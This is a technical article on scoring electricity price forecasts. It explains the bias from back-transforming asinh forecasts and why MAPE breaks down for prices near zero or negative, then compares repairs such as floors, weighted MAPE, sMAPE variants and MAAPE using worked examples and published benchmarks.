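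Serafin and Weron (2024), in *Loss functions in regression models*, raise a different objection, that the study measured statistical accuracy rather than profit. They fitted models of German day-ahead prices with several loss functions and used the forecasts to trade with a simulated battery from 2021 to 2024. The choice of loss affected profits, and in most cases the most profitable loss was one they had designed for the trading task.

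### Forecasts made on a transformed scale

A mismatch can also arise without anyone choosing it, because many price forecasters fit their models to prices compressed with the inverse hyperbolic sine. They first subtract a typical price a and divide by a measure of spread b:

asinh(z) = log(z + √(z² + 1)), where z = (price − a)/b

Ziel and Weron, who proposed this transformation as an automatic choice for many markets in *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (2018), point out that it is almost linear near a and logarithmic for spikes in either direction. The forecaster then fits the model by least squares, forecasts the transformed price and converts it back with the hyperbolic sine, sinh:

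forecast price = a + b × sinh(forecast of the transformed price)

Least squares estimates the mean of the transformed price. Applying sinh to that mean does not give the mean price, because the sinh of an average differs from the average of the sinhs. Applying sinh to the median of the transformed price does give the median price, because sinh preserves order and so keeps half of the probability on each side. If the errors on the transformed scale are symmetric, their mean is also their median, so applying sinh to the least-squares forecast gives the median price. *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias* (2026) shows that the bias in the mean arises with any non-linear transformation, and credits Arthur Goldberger with noting in 1968 that the median does not have this bias.

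In the three-price example, with a = 60 and b = 50, the transformed prices are −0.88, 0 and 2.62. Their mean is 0.26, which converts back to €73. This forecast is much closer to the median of €60 than to the mean of €113, but it differs from the median because the transformed prices are still skewed. Its expected RMSE is 151, against 145 for the mean, and its expected MAE is 91, against 83 for the median.

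If the errors on the transformed scale are normal with standard deviation σ, the mean price is exp(σ²/2) times as far from a as the price given by the plain conversion. Suppose a is €60, b is €30, σ is 0.6 and the forecast of the transformed price is 2. The plain conversion gives €169, but the mean price is €190. For a transformed forecast of −2, the plain conversion gives −€49 and the mean is −€70. The plain conversion puts the forecast too close to a whether the price is above or below a, and the gap is widest for spikes, which count most under RMSE.

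Narajewski and Ziel (2018), in *Econometric modelling and forecasting of intraday electricity prices*, tested a correction that estimates the mean price without assuming normal errors. They add each of the model's errors from the past 365 days in turn to the forecast on the transformed scale, convert the 365 results back to prices and average them. They applied the correction to forecasts of German intraday prices made about three hours before delivery, for 1,003 days from January 2016 to September 2018. The table gives the scores, in €/MWh, of a small regression on recent prices, the auction price and the day of the week.

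| Version of the model | MAE, hourly | RMSE, hourly | MAE, quarter-hourly | RMSE, quarter-hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices not transformed | 3.50 | 5.44 | 6.98 | 10.53 |
| Transformed, plain conversion | 3.44 | 5.49 | 6.86 | 10.63 |
| Transformed, corrected conversion | 3.44 | 5.42 | 6.90 | 10.46 |

Transforming the prices and using the plain conversion improved MAE but worsened RMSE, as expected in theory. With the correction, the transformed model had the lowest RMSE of the three. For quarter-hourly prices, the correction also raised MAE slightly, as expected when a forecast moves from the median towards the mean. The differences are only 1% to 2%, and the RMSE differences are about as large as their sampling uncertainty of roughly €0.1. The differences would probably be larger for day-ahead prices, because the bias grows with σ and a forecast made a day ahead is less certain than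 one made three hours ahead.

The theory fits less well for a larger model with more than 16,000 candidate variables. Narajewski and Ziel fitted it with the lasso, a method that shrinks coefficients towards zero. The correction lowered its RMSE by 4% to 5%, but it also lowered its MAE by more than 4%, so the plain conversion was not giving the median there either. One possible reason is that the lasso pulls forecasts towards the centre and the correction happens to push them back out.

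The correction also has the weakness that it applies the same past errors to every forecast, although errors are likely to be larger on days when supply is tight. *Heterogeneous Elasticities* notes the same weakness in earlier work that used this kind of averaging with asinh. An alternative is to forecast a full distribution on the transformed scale, simulate many prices from it and convert each one back, as *Expectile regression averaging method for probabilistic forecasting of electricity prices* (2024) does.

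Many price studies still use the plain conversion. Serafin and Weron use it, although they refer readers to Narajewski and Ziel for a more accurate one. Grivas and colleagues also use it for their six methods, which all aim at the mean of the transformed price. Their comparison of the six is probably fair, because the same bias affects all of them. But their RMSEs are likely to be somewhat higher than the same models could achieve with a more accurate conversion, so comparing them with the RMSE of a model fitted directly to prices in euros would favour that model.

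## Why MAPE fails when prices are near or below zero

For n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ and actuals y₁ to yₙ, the formula for mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is:

MAPE = 100% × (|e₁|/|y₁| + |e₂|/|y₂| + … + |eₙ|/|yₙ|) / n

MAPE has no units, so changing the currency or doubling all prices doesn't affect it. Even a reader who doesn't know the market can make some sense of "5% off on average". Most textbooks recommended MAPE when *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* appeared in 2006, and it had been the primary metric of the M-competition, a forecasting contest with results published in 1982.

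### Where MAPE works

MAPE is a reasonable choice for quantities that stay far above zero. In *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2016), De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues cite an electricity consumption forecasting contest that the French company GdF ecometering scored with MAPE. They also consider it relevant in finance, where people often measure gains and losses in relative terms. *Short-Term Electricity-Load Forecasting by Deep Learning* (2024), a survey of demand forecasting, lists MAPE among the usual metrics, along with MSE, RMSE and MAE.

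If a country's demand moves between 40 and 70 gigawatts, an error of 1 gigawatt is 2.5% of the lowest demand and 1.4% of the highest. MAPE therefore gives the same error at most 1.75 times as much weight when demand is low as when it is high, so it will usually rank models much as MAE does.

For the six prices in the worked example, the same calculation gives a factor of 600. A €1 error is 200% of the €0.50 price and a third of 1% of the €300 price.

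MAPE can have a milder form of this problem with demand data when the system is small or often idle. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) shows percentage errors rising sharply during hours of low demand in two datasets, one of bike rentals in Seoul and one of power consumption, although the absolute errors stayed modest. The average MAPE was only 16.6% for the bikes and 3.5% for the power data.

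### MAPE on the six prices

The table gives the percentage errors of forecasts A and B, and of a third forecast that is zero in every hour.

| Hour | Actual (€/MWh) | Percentage error of A | Percentage error of B | Percentage error of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 2.5% | 17.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 120 | 4.2% | 11.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 20 | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 800% | 2,800% | 100% |
| 5 | −10 | 30% | 140% | 100% |
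| 6 | 300 | 20% | 4.7% | 100% |
| **MAPE** | | **144%** | **507%** | **100%** |

The forecast of zero has the lowest MAPE of the three, but its MAE is €88, compared with €12.7 for A and €14 for B. It would be useless to a generator or a trader.

Hour 4 accounts for 92% of A's total percentage error, although A missed that price by only €4. Without hour 4, A's MAPE would be 13%. The spike, which A missed by €60, accounts for about 2% of the total. If A had forecast the spike exactly, its MAE would have fallen from €12.7 to €2.7, but its MAPE only from 144% to 141%.

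### Prices at zero and just beside it

If the actual price is zero, the percentage error requires dividing by zero. It is infinite when the forecast is nonzero and undefined when the forecast is also zero, so a perfect forecast has no score. De Myttenaere and colleagues set the undefined case to 100% by convention, so under their definition a perfect forecast of a zero price has a 100% error.

A single hour with a price of exactly zero leaves MAPE undefined for the whole test period. Montel's counts for the first half of 2026 imply 61 such hours in France and 8 in Germany. Grivas and colleagues observe that day-ahead prices tend to "stick" to zero, so these hours are much more common than they would be if prices fell smoothly through zero.

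Prices near zero cause more trouble in practice than prices of exactly zero, because the software raises no error and the score looks normal. A forecast that misses a price of €0.01 by €5 has a percentage error of 50,000%. That hour alone adds 5.7 percentage points to the MAPE for a year of 8,760 hours.

Low prices also cluster in particular hours. Koechlin, Bovera and Secchi (2025), in *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series*, studied the Italian, German and French markets in 2023 and 2024, where prices often dropped at midday. They forecast the supply and demand curves and took the price where the two cross. In Italy and France, this reduced the MAE in midday hours by up to 27% compared with leading models that forecast the price directly. A whole-day MAPE would probably exaggerate that gain, because the midday hours would make up most of the score.

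### Negative prices

The formula above divides by the absolute value of the price. Some definitions leave out the absolute value signs in the denominator, which makes no difference for demand or sales. When the price is negative, omitting them makes the percentage error negative, so a bad forecast improves the score.

If the absolute error were divided by the price instead of the price's absolute value, hour 5's contribution to A's total in the six-price example would change from +30% to −30%, and A's MAPE would fall from 144% to 134%. If A had forecast €290 for that hour, when the price was −€10, the hour would contribute −3,000% and A's "MAPE" would be −361%. In a real test period with a few negative prices among thousands of positive ones, the average would stay positive and the mistake would be hard to see.

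Another common version replaces any price below a small positive number with that number. *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pratap, 2026) divides by the price or by one millionth, whichever is larger. This has no effect on the paper's results, because every price in the test period was positive. For the six prices, the same rule would divide A's €3 error in hour 5 by one millionth and give a MAPE of about 50 million per cent.

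With the absolute value, the calculation works, but the result is hard to interpret. A forecast of −€20 for a price of −€10 is 100% off, and so is a forecast of €0. It is unclear how a battery operator, who earns money on the difference in euros between two prices, could use either percentage.

### Percentages of a price with no floor

A percentage error makes sense only on a scale with a natural zero. Demand has one, since consumption can't be negative, but temperature in degrees Celsius does not. A forecast of 11 °C on a day that reaches 10 °C is 10% off, but if both temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit, the forecast is 51.8 against 50, or 3.6% off.

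A zero electricity price has an economic meaning, because sellers pay to produce when the price is below it. But zero is not a lower limit, and adding a fixed amount to every price can greatly change the percentage errors.

Suppose a customer pays the exchange price plus a fixed network charge of €20 per megawatt-hour, which is known in advance and included in the forecasts. The errors in euros stay the same, but A's MAPE falls from 144% to 13% and B's from 507% to 45%. With a charge of €10 instead, the price in hour 5 is exactly zero and MAPE is undefined for both forecasts.

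### Errors towards zero cost less

MAPE's bias towards low forecasts becomes a bias towards zero once prices can be negative. If the price is −€100, any forecast between −€100 and zero is at most 100% off, while a forecast of −€300 is 200% off.

When the German price hit −€500 around 1 May 2026, a forecast of zero would have been off by €500, or 100%. A forecast of −€20 for a price of −€1 is off by €19, or 1,900%, so it counts 19 times as much in MAPE. A forecaster can therefore lower the expected MAPE by pulling forecasts towards zero whenever a price near zero is possible, whether the price is likely to be positive or negative.

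### Why a longer test period does not settle the score

A longer test period makes most metrics more reliable, because the average of many errors approaches its expected value. It does not make MAPE more reliable if prices near zero are likely enough, because the expected absolute percentage error is then infinite.

Suppose prices close to zero are spread evenly, so that each €1 band has probability f, and that the forecast misses these prices by about e euros. At a price of y euros the percentage error is e/y. Positive prices between a and b euros then add this much to the expected percentage error:

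f × e × ln(b/a)

The amount that prices between a and b add to the expected MAPE depends only on the ratio of b to a. Prices between 10 cents and €1 therefore add as much as prices between 1 and 10 cents, or between 0.1 and 1 cent. There are infinitely many such bands, and each adds the same amount, so the total is infinite. It can be finite only if the errors shrink towards zero as the price does, and a day-ahead forecaster cannot know which hours will clear within a cent of zero.

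De Myttenaere and colleagues prove in general that every fixed forecast has a finite expected percentage error only if the probability of a price of exactly zero is zero and the probability of a price within ε of zero shrinks fast enough as ε does. A probability proportional to ε, as in the even spread above, shrinks too slowly, but one proportional to ε² shrinks fast enough. If either condition fails, every forecast has an infinite expected percentage error except a forecast of zero, which always scores exactly 100%. Day-ahead markets with hours at exactly zero already fail the first condition.

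Exchanges quote prices in whole cents, so no nonzero price is closer to zero than one cent, and the expected MAPE is finite if the forecaster drops the zeros. But MAPE can still vary widely from year to year. Suppose that 1% of prices fall within each €1 band on either side of zero and that the forecast misses them by €5. An average year then has between one and two hours at plus or minus one cent, and each adds 5.7 percentage points to the year's MAPE. A year with four such hours would have a MAPE 23 points higher than a year with none, even if the forecaster was equally good in both.

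Over many years the average would converge, but to a value that depends on how prices are rounded. If the exchange quoted prices to a tenth of a cent, the expected MAPE would be about 23 percentage points higher, even though the market and the forecasts were the same.

### The five-market benchmark

Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this failure on real prices in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*. They compared eight models in five markets, each over a test period of 104 weeks, and published all the scores. Four of the models were deep neural networks with the same design but different settings, numbered 1 to 4 below. The other four were versions of LEAR, a linear regression that uses the lasso to choose among 247 variables, and each used a different amount of past data, from 8 weeks to 4 years.

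The table compares MAPE with MAE and symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which divides each absolute error by the average of the absolute values of the actual price and the forecast. The PJM prices are for the part of Illinois around Chicago.

| Market | Test years | MAPE, lowest to highest | sMAPE, lowest to highest | Model with the lowest MAE | Model with the lowest MAPE | MAE rank of that model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
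| Nordic countries | 2017–2018 | 5.5%–6.4% | 5.0%–5.7% | Network 2 | Network 2 | 1st |
| PJM (United States) | 2017–2018 | 29%–33% | 12%–14% | Network 4 | Network 1 | 3rd |
| Belgium | 2015–2016 | 23%–33% | 14%–17% | Network 3 | LEAR, 4 years | 6th |
| France | 2015–2016 | 15%–19% | 12%–14% | Network 3 | LEAR, 4 years | 6th |
| Germany | 2016–2017 | 83%–133% | 15%–17% | Network 1 | Network 2 | 3rd |

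The German MAPEs are five to eight times the sMAPEs of the same models. Lago and colleagues attribute this to negative prices and prices very close to zero.

Seven of the eight models had a MAPE above 100% on German prices, so a forecast of zero in every hour would have had a lower MAPE. Yet all eight had an MAE less than half that of a forecast that repeated the price from a week earlier.

A small number of hours could have caused this. The German test period had 17,472 hours, and network 1 had an MAE of €3.60. If its MAPE had been 15% without the lowest prices, about 43 hours priced at one cent, each missed by €3.60, would have raised it to the reported 103%. The real prices near zero were no doubt more varied, but the calculation shows that a very small share of the data can determine the score.

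Differences in MAPE between models are just as sensitive to a few prices near zero. Network 2 had a MAPE 20 points lower than network 1, although its MAE was 3 cents higher. Ten hours at one cent could account for the whole difference in MAPE. Lago and colleagues also averaged the forecasts of the four networks, which reduced the German MAE to €3.44, lower than that of any single model. But the average had a MAPE of 96%, compared with 83% for network 2.

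In Belgium and France, the LEAR model with 4 years of data had the lowest MAPE of the eight models, but it ranked sixth by MAE and had the highest sMAPE. The same model had both the lowest MAE and the lowest sMAPE in every market except Germany, where the model with the lowest sMAPE had an MAE less than half a cent above the lowest.

MAPE and MAE reward different forecasts, so some difference in their rankings is expected and does not prove MAPE wrong. The size of the MAPE scores is stronger evidence against the metric, because it is unrelated to how useful the forecasts were. Lago and colleagues conclude that research on electricity prices should avoid MAPE.

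MAPE can fail even without negative prices. In the American market data, prices were never negative and rarely zero, yet MAPE was more than twice sMAPE for every model, presumably because some positive prices were very low.

MAPE behaved well only in the Nordic market, where prices were always positive, rarely zero and seldom spiked. It may no longer do so. The eight models had sMAPEs of 5% to 6% there in 2017 and 2018. For 2022 to 2025, Grivas and colleagues report sMAPEs of 30% in the Oslo area, 59% in the Stockholm area and 68% in Finland for Boosting with Multiple Testing, the model with the lowest MAE in all three. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and price series, but a rise this large suggests that Nordic prices are now often close enough to zero to distort MAPE there too.

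### Who still reports MAPE

Several recent studies of electricity prices leave MAPE out. Grivas and colleagues acknowledge that it is common and that its lack of scale makes price areas easier to compare, but they omit it because it becomes extremely large for prices near zero and is undefined for prices of exactly zero. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) uses RMSE, MAE and sMAPE, and prefers sMAPE because zero values make MAPE unstable. Gani and colleagues also report sMAPE instead of MAPE for Australia. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026), which covers Germany, Poland and Spain from 2021 to 2025, reports MAE, RMSE and a score for full probability distributions, but no percentage error.

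Pratap still reports MAPE, but for a market where it does little harm. The study covers India's green day-ahead market, an auction for renewable power with a separate price for every 15 minutes. Between 1 January and 14 September 2026, prices ranged from 411 rupees per megawatt-hour to the cap of 10,000, and about a quarter were at or very near the cap. The main model had an MAE of 398 rupees per megawatt-hour and a MAPE of 9.57%. Pratap notes that MAPE gives more weight to errors at low prices, and here an error at the lowest price counts 24 times as much as the same error at the cap. This distorts the average, but much less than the factor of 600 in the six-price example, and no single period could dominate an average over 24,672 periods.

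In *NSW-EPNews*, Bi, Jin and colleagues (2025) used MAPE to evaluate statistical models and language models on half-hourly electricity prices from New South Wales. They warn that MAPE is unstable near zero, which Australian prices often approach, and they removed prices of exactly zero before computing it. Prices just above and below zero remained, and the reported MAPEs run from 458% to 3,714%. Always forecasting zero gives a MAPE of 100%, so it would have had a lower MAPE than every model in every period they tested.

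The choice of metric also changed how the models ranked. Bi and colleagues tested three conventional models on 2020 to 2024, on 2022 to 2024 and on 2024 alone. In all three periods, ARIMA, a standard statistical model that extrapolates from recent prices, had the lowest MAE of the three, but a linear regression had the lowest MAPE. For 2024, ARIMA also had a lower MAE than the language model ChatGPT-4o without worked examples in its prompt (89 against 98 Australian dollars), but a much higher MAPE (1,714% against 1,003%).

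## Repairs to MAPE and what each costs

The repairs to mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) are all meant to keep the score in per cent while preventing prices near zero from dominating it. On the six prices, unrepaired MAPE is 144% for forecast A, 507% for forecast B and 100% for a forecast of zero in every hour. A useful repair should at least rank the zero forecast last, because its mean absolute error (MAE) is seven times A's.

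### Cut-offs and floors

The simplest repair drops every hour whose price is within some cut-off c of zero and averages the percentage errors of the rest. A close relative keeps those hours but puts a floor under the denominator:

percentage error with a floor = |e| / max(|y|, c)

Here e is the forecast error and y the actual price. The table applies both repairs to the six prices.

| Cut-off or floor | Cut-off: A | Cut-off: B | Floor: A | Floor: B |
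|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 144% | 507% | 144% | 507% |
| €1 | 13% | 49% | 78% | 274% |
| €15 | 9% | 26% | 14% | 48% |
| €50 | 9% | 11% | 7% | 20% |
| €100 | 12% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

A's score ranges from 6% to 144%, depending on a number the evaluator picks. A €100 cut-off reverses the ranking, because it leaves only the hours priced at €120 and €300, where B did better overall. With a floor of €1, the forecast of zero scores 92% and still beats B.

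The score does not level off as the cut-off c is lowered. In the earlier example of prices spread evenly around zero, each tenfold reduction of c raises the expected MAPE by about 23 percentage points under either repair.

Dropping only prices of exactly zero, as Bi and colleagues did, removes the infinite terms but leaves the very large ones. It doesn't affect the six prices, because none is exactly zero. Dropping only the negative price worsens A's score to 167%, because hour 4 then makes up a larger share of the average.

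A wider cut-off discards hours that matter commercially. In the first half of 2026, dropping every price at or below zero would have removed 7% of hours in Germany and 11% in France. Battery operators want to charge in those hours, and wind farm owners have to decide whether to switch off. A model that forecast €200 for all of them would get the same MAPE as one that forecast them perfectly, if their other forecasts were identical.

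Gani and colleagues handle the extremes better. They compute the errors over all prices, then report them separately for the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of prices. The separate scores can't replace the overall one, because a model that always forecasts low will score well on the lowest prices.

Exclusions are most harmful when they depend on the forecast. Bi and colleagues drop both the forecast and the actual price for any hour for which a language model returned no usable number. When they prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to reason step by step, its output broke the required format in 36% of cases without worked examples in the prompt and in 45% with them. They acknowledge that some of the apparent gain in accuracy may come from leaving these failures out. Any exclusion should remove the same hours for every model.

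### The floors in software

Many programming libraries already have a floor, but it is far too small to help with low prices. According to the documentation of *mean_absolute_percentage_error* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the result is a ratio instead of a percentage, so 2 means 200%, and an actual of zero produces a very large number instead of infinity. In one example with four values, the forecast misses an actual of zero by 0.1, and the result is about 1.1 × 10¹⁴, or 11 quadrillion per cent.

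The floor in scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._regression* is the rounding precision of 64-bit floating-point numbers, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. It prevents division by zero but has no effect on a price as low as one cent.

Other Python libraries make different choices. ETNA's *mape* uses a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, and yohou's *MeanAbsolutePercentageError* adds 10⁻⁸ to the denominator. causalml's function drops actuals that are too close to zero without a warning.

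Suppose a year of 8,760 hours has one price of zero, which the forecast missed by €5. That hour adds about 5.7 million percentage points to the year's MAPE in yohou. It adds ten million times as much in ETNA, and 4.5 times ETNA's figure in scikit-learn. In causalml it adds nothing, and the score looks normal. Two researchers with identical forecasts could therefore publish very different MAPEs if they used different libraries.

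A large enough floor also changes which forecast scores best. In the earlier three-price example, the best forecast under MAPE stays at €10 with any floor up to about €34, then jumps to €60, the best forecast under MAE. Once the floor is above the highest price in the test period, the score is MAE divided by the floor.

### Weighted MAPE

Weighted MAPE (wMAPE) adds up the errors and the prices separately and divides only once:

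wMAPE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / (|y₁| + |y₂| + … + |yₙ|)

The absolute prices in the example add up to €530.50. A's errors add up to €76 and B's to €84, so A's wMAPE is 14.3% and B's is 15.8%. A forecast of zero in every hour always has a wMAPE of 100%.

The name comes from another way of writing the same formula, as an average of the percentage errors weighted by each hour's share of the total absolute price. Hour 4, at €0.50, has a weight of 0.09%, so A's 800% error there adds only 0.75 percentage points.

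Dividing both sums by n shows that wMAPE is MAE divided by the average absolute price. Models tested on the same period share that denominator, so wMAPE ranks them exactly as MAE does. It also has the same best forecast, the median. wMAPE is the safest repair for a reader who wants a percentage.

The wMAPE still depends on the price level. An MAE of €20 gives a wMAPE of 20% when prices average €100 and 40% when they average €50. But adding a fixed amount to every price changes wMAPE much less than MAPE. The €20 network charge that cut A's MAPE from 144% to 13% only lowers its wMAPE from 14.3% to 12.1%.

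Low prices become a problem again if the forecaster computes wMAPE over short windows and averages the results. With the six hours split into three pairs, the second pair has prices of €20 and €0.50, and B's wMAPE for that pair is 137%. The average over the three pairs is 18% for A and 53% for B, which is more than triple B's score over all six hours, with the same errors. With one-hour windows, the average is simply MAPE. Daily windows are safer, but even a whole day's average price can be low, as on a sunny spring Sunday. Averaging daily scores can also rank models differently from MAE, because an error of €10 counts more on a day when prices are low.

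The denominator of wMAPE must use absolute prices. Suppose a price is −€40 in 12 hours of a day and €41 in the other 12, and a model has an MAE of €10. The average absolute price is €40.50, so the wMAPE is 25%. The signed average is only €0.50, and dividing by it would give 2,000%. If the signed average were negative, the score would be negative too.

Some forecasters instead divide the MAE by the average of the fitting data. According to the Modern Forecasting blog post *Are you sure you’re precise*, this score can change dramatically when the level of the series moves. If prices averaged €60 in the fitting data and €120 in the test period, an MAE of €18 would be 30% of the fitting average but 15% of the test average.

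"W-MAPE" can also stand for winsorised MAPE, as it does in *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026). This metric replaces the most extreme percentage errors with less extreme ones before averaging. Replacing the highest and lowest of the six percentage errors with the next highest and next lowest gives A a score of 16% and B a score of 65%. Winsorising works only while prices near zero make up a smaller share than the errors being capped. The study caps 10%, but Spain had prices below zero in at least 14% of hours in the first half of 2026.

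### Symmetric MAPE

Other repairs put the forecast in the denominator. SAS (2011) describes four alternatives that Stephan Kolassa and Roland Martin examined that year, the simplest of which divides the error by the forecast instead of the actual. On the six prices, A scores 29% and B 87%. The measure is undefined when the forecast is zero, and it favours high forecasts as strongly as MAPE favours low ones. In the three-price example, the best forecast by this measure is €400, a price with only a 20% probability.

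Symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides by the average size of the two:

sMAPE = 100% × average of 2|y − f| / (|y| + |f|)

where f is the forecast.

| Hour | Actual (€/MWh) | Forecast A | sMAPE term of A | Forecast B | sMAPE term of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 2.5% | 94 | 16% |
| 2 | 120 | 115 | 4.3% | 106 | 12% |
| 3 | 20 | 22 | 9.5% | 34 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 160% | 14.5 | 187% |
| 5 | −10 | −7 | 35% | 4 | 200% |
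| 6 | 300 | 240 | 22% | 286 | 4.8% |
| **sMAPE** | | | **39%** | | **79%** |

sMAPE cannot exceed 200% in any hour, so its expected value is always finite, and a longer test period makes it more reliable, which is not true of MAPE. Forecasting zero in every hour scores 200%, the worst possible result, so that forecast no longer wins. But hour 4 still accounts for 68% of A's total.

The cap causes a new problem with negative prices. When the actual and the forecast have opposite signs, the absolute error equals the sum of their absolute values, so the term is always 200%. A forecast of €0.10 for a price of −€0.10 scores as badly as a forecast of €300 for a price of −€10, although one is off by 20 cents and the other by €310. If B had forecast €400 for hour 5 instead of €4, its sMAPE would still be 79%.

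Prices of exactly zero have the same effect. Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, points out that the term is then 200% for any forecast other than zero. If the forecast is also zero, the formula divides zero by zero, and the evaluator has to decide what error to assign to a perfect forecast. A model that never forecast a price at or below zero would have scored 200% in every hour when the price was zero or negative. Those hours alone would have added 14 percentage points to its sMAPE in Germany in the first half of 2026 and 22 in France.

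It is hard to say in general which forecast minimises expected sMAPE, and *Modern Forecasting* calls this a complete mystery. In the three-price example it is €60, the median. When the sign of the price is uncertain, the best forecast under sMAPE can be far from the median. Suppose a midday price is −€1 with probability 0.48, €20 with probability 0.26 and €100 with probability 0.26. The median is €20, but a forecast of −€1 has an expected sMAPE of 104%, against 131% for €20, because only a negative forecast avoids the cap when the price is −€1, the most likely outcome.

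### What "symmetric" means, and which formula

sMAPE was meant to correct MAPE's heavier penalty on forecasts that are too high. With an actual of 150 and a forecast of 100, the percentage error is 33%, and with the two numbers swapped it is 50%. sMAPE is 40% in both cases.

sMAPE is symmetric only in that sense. Goodwin and Lawton (1999) showed in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric mean absolute percentage error* that it treats forecasts above and below the same actual differently. If the actual is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 are both 10% off under MAPE, but sMAPE is 10.5% for the low one and 9.5% for the high one. The gap grows with the error. A forecast of 0 scores 200% and a forecast of 200 scores 67%. For a positive price, sMAPE therefore penalizes a given miss in euros more when the forecast is too low.

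Papers use the name "symmetric MAPE" (sMAPE) for different formulas. In *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, the statistician Rob Hyndman traces the confusion back to 1985 and finds that several of the original papers make wrong claims about the possible range of the scores. He admits that his own paper with Anne Koehler, *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, got the direction of MAPE's asymmetry backwards.

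| Where the formula appears | Divides the absolute error by | Range | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985) and the M3 forecasting competition (2000) | half of (y + f) | no limits | 27% | −32% |
| Makridakis (1993) | half of \|y + f\| | 0 to infinity | 39% | 123% |
| Chen and Yang (2004) | half of (\|y\| + \|f\|) | 0% to 200% | 39% | 79% |
| *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models* (2025) | \|y\| + \|f\| | 0% to 100% | 19% | 39% |

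All of these definitions agree when prices and forecasts are positive, except the last, which is always half of Chen and Yang's. With Armstrong's formula, B's forecast of €4 for a price of −€10 makes the denominator negative, so B gets a negative score and beats A. Hyndman considers Chen and Yang's version the most sensible, "if the sMAPE is to be used at all". He could not reproduce the published M3 scores with any of the definitions.

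The missing factor of 2 is easy to overlook. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* describes the denominator as the average of the actual and predicted values, but its printed formula divides by their sum. Its sMAPEs have to be doubled to be comparable with those in most other electricity price studies. Under the printed formula, B scores 39%, the same as A under the usual one. Gani and colleagues leave out their definition of sMAPE "for brevity", so readers have to guess which one they used. The documentation for *SMAPE* in permetrics, another Python library, lists four variants.

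sMAPE can be repaired in its turn. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) found it unstable on demand data with values near zero and put a constant of 0.1 into the denominator. That brings back the problem of the floor. For electricity prices, 0.1 would mean 10 cents per megawatt-hour if the prices are in €/MWh, but €1 if they are in cents per kilowatt-hour.

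### Finland and Germany

The 2022–2025 results of Grivas and colleagues show how much low prices still affect sMAPE. The table gives the scores of Boosting with Multiple Testing. The last column is relative MAE (rMAE), which is the model's MAE divided by the MAE of a forecast that repeats the price from a week earlier.

| Market | sMAPE | MAE (€/MWh) | rMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany and Luxembourg | 29.9% | 20.0 | 0.43 |
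| Norway (Oslo area) | 29.9% | 15.0 | 0.50 |
| France | 35.3% | 19.9 | 0.50 |
| Spain | 37.0% | 15.5 | 0.50 |
| Sweden (Stockholm area) | 58.8% | 25.1 | 0.55 |
| Finland | 68.4% | 29.7 | 0.53 |

Finland's sMAPE is 2.3 times Germany's, which overstates how much worse the Finnish forecasts were. Their errors were about 1.5 times as large in euros, and about 1.2 times as large when measured by rMAE, which divides them by the errors from using last week's price as the forecast.

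Norway's rMAE is almost the same as Finland's, but its sMAPE is less than half as high and identical to Germany's. The most likely reason is that Finnish prices were near zero or negative much more often. When the price is €2 and the forecast is €10, the sMAPE term is 133%, while the same €8 error at a price of €80 gives about 10%. The difference remains in forecasts of the daily average price, where the same method had an sMAPE of 52% in Finland and 18% in Germany.

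sMAPE can also change the ranking of methods within one market. In Finland, the method FarmSelect had a lower MAE than OCMT (€35.5 against €38.9) but a higher sMAPE (83% against 79%), and the same happened in Sweden. All six methods faced the same prices, so here the difference comes from where each method made its errors. FarmSelect was presumably less accurate when prices were low.

The 2025 benchmark found a similar split for 2024 in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Austria and Belgium. Among its simplest baselines, repeating each hour's price from the previous day had the lowest MAE and RMSE. But repeating the last known price for the whole of the next day had the lowest sMAPE, even though it ignores the daily price pattern. This flat forecast may have scored well because repeating yesterday's midday prices often means forecasting a price near zero or below it, where each miss adds an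 error of up to 200%.

Kolassa concludes that sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and should not be used. Evidence from electricity supports this warning for today's markets. sMAPE did better in the five-market benchmark by Lago and colleagues, but that benchmark ends in 2018, when low prices were rarer.

### The arctangent version

In 2016 Kim and Kim proposed the mean arctangent absolute percentage error (MAAPE), which applies the arctangent to each percentage error before averaging:

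MAAPE = average of arctan(|e| / |y|)

The arctangent of the error divided by the price is the angle opposite the error in a right-angled triangle whose two short sides are the error and the price. This angle approaches a right angle as the price shrinks toward zero, so no hour can score more than π/2, or about 1.57. An hour with an actual price of zero scores exactly π/2, unless the forecast is also zero, in which case the term is still undefined.

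Small percentage errors hardly change, so 10% becomes 0.0997 and 20% becomes 0.197. Large ones end up close together near the limit, so 800% becomes 1.45 and 2,800% becomes 1.54. On the six prices, forecast A scores 0.35, forecast B 0.57 and the forecast of zero 0.79.

Because of the cap, MAAPE barely distinguishes bad forecasts of low prices from worse ones. In hour 4, A missed by €4 and B by €14, but their terms differ by only 6%. Hour 4 still makes up 69% of A's score, about the same as under sMAPE. The bias towards low forecasts can also remain. In the three-price example, a forecast of €10 has the lowest expected MAAPE, at 0.50, against 0.55 for €60.

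MAAPE is also the hardest of these scores to explain, because an average angle of 0.35 radians is neither an amount in euros nor a percentage like MAPE.

### The median percentage error

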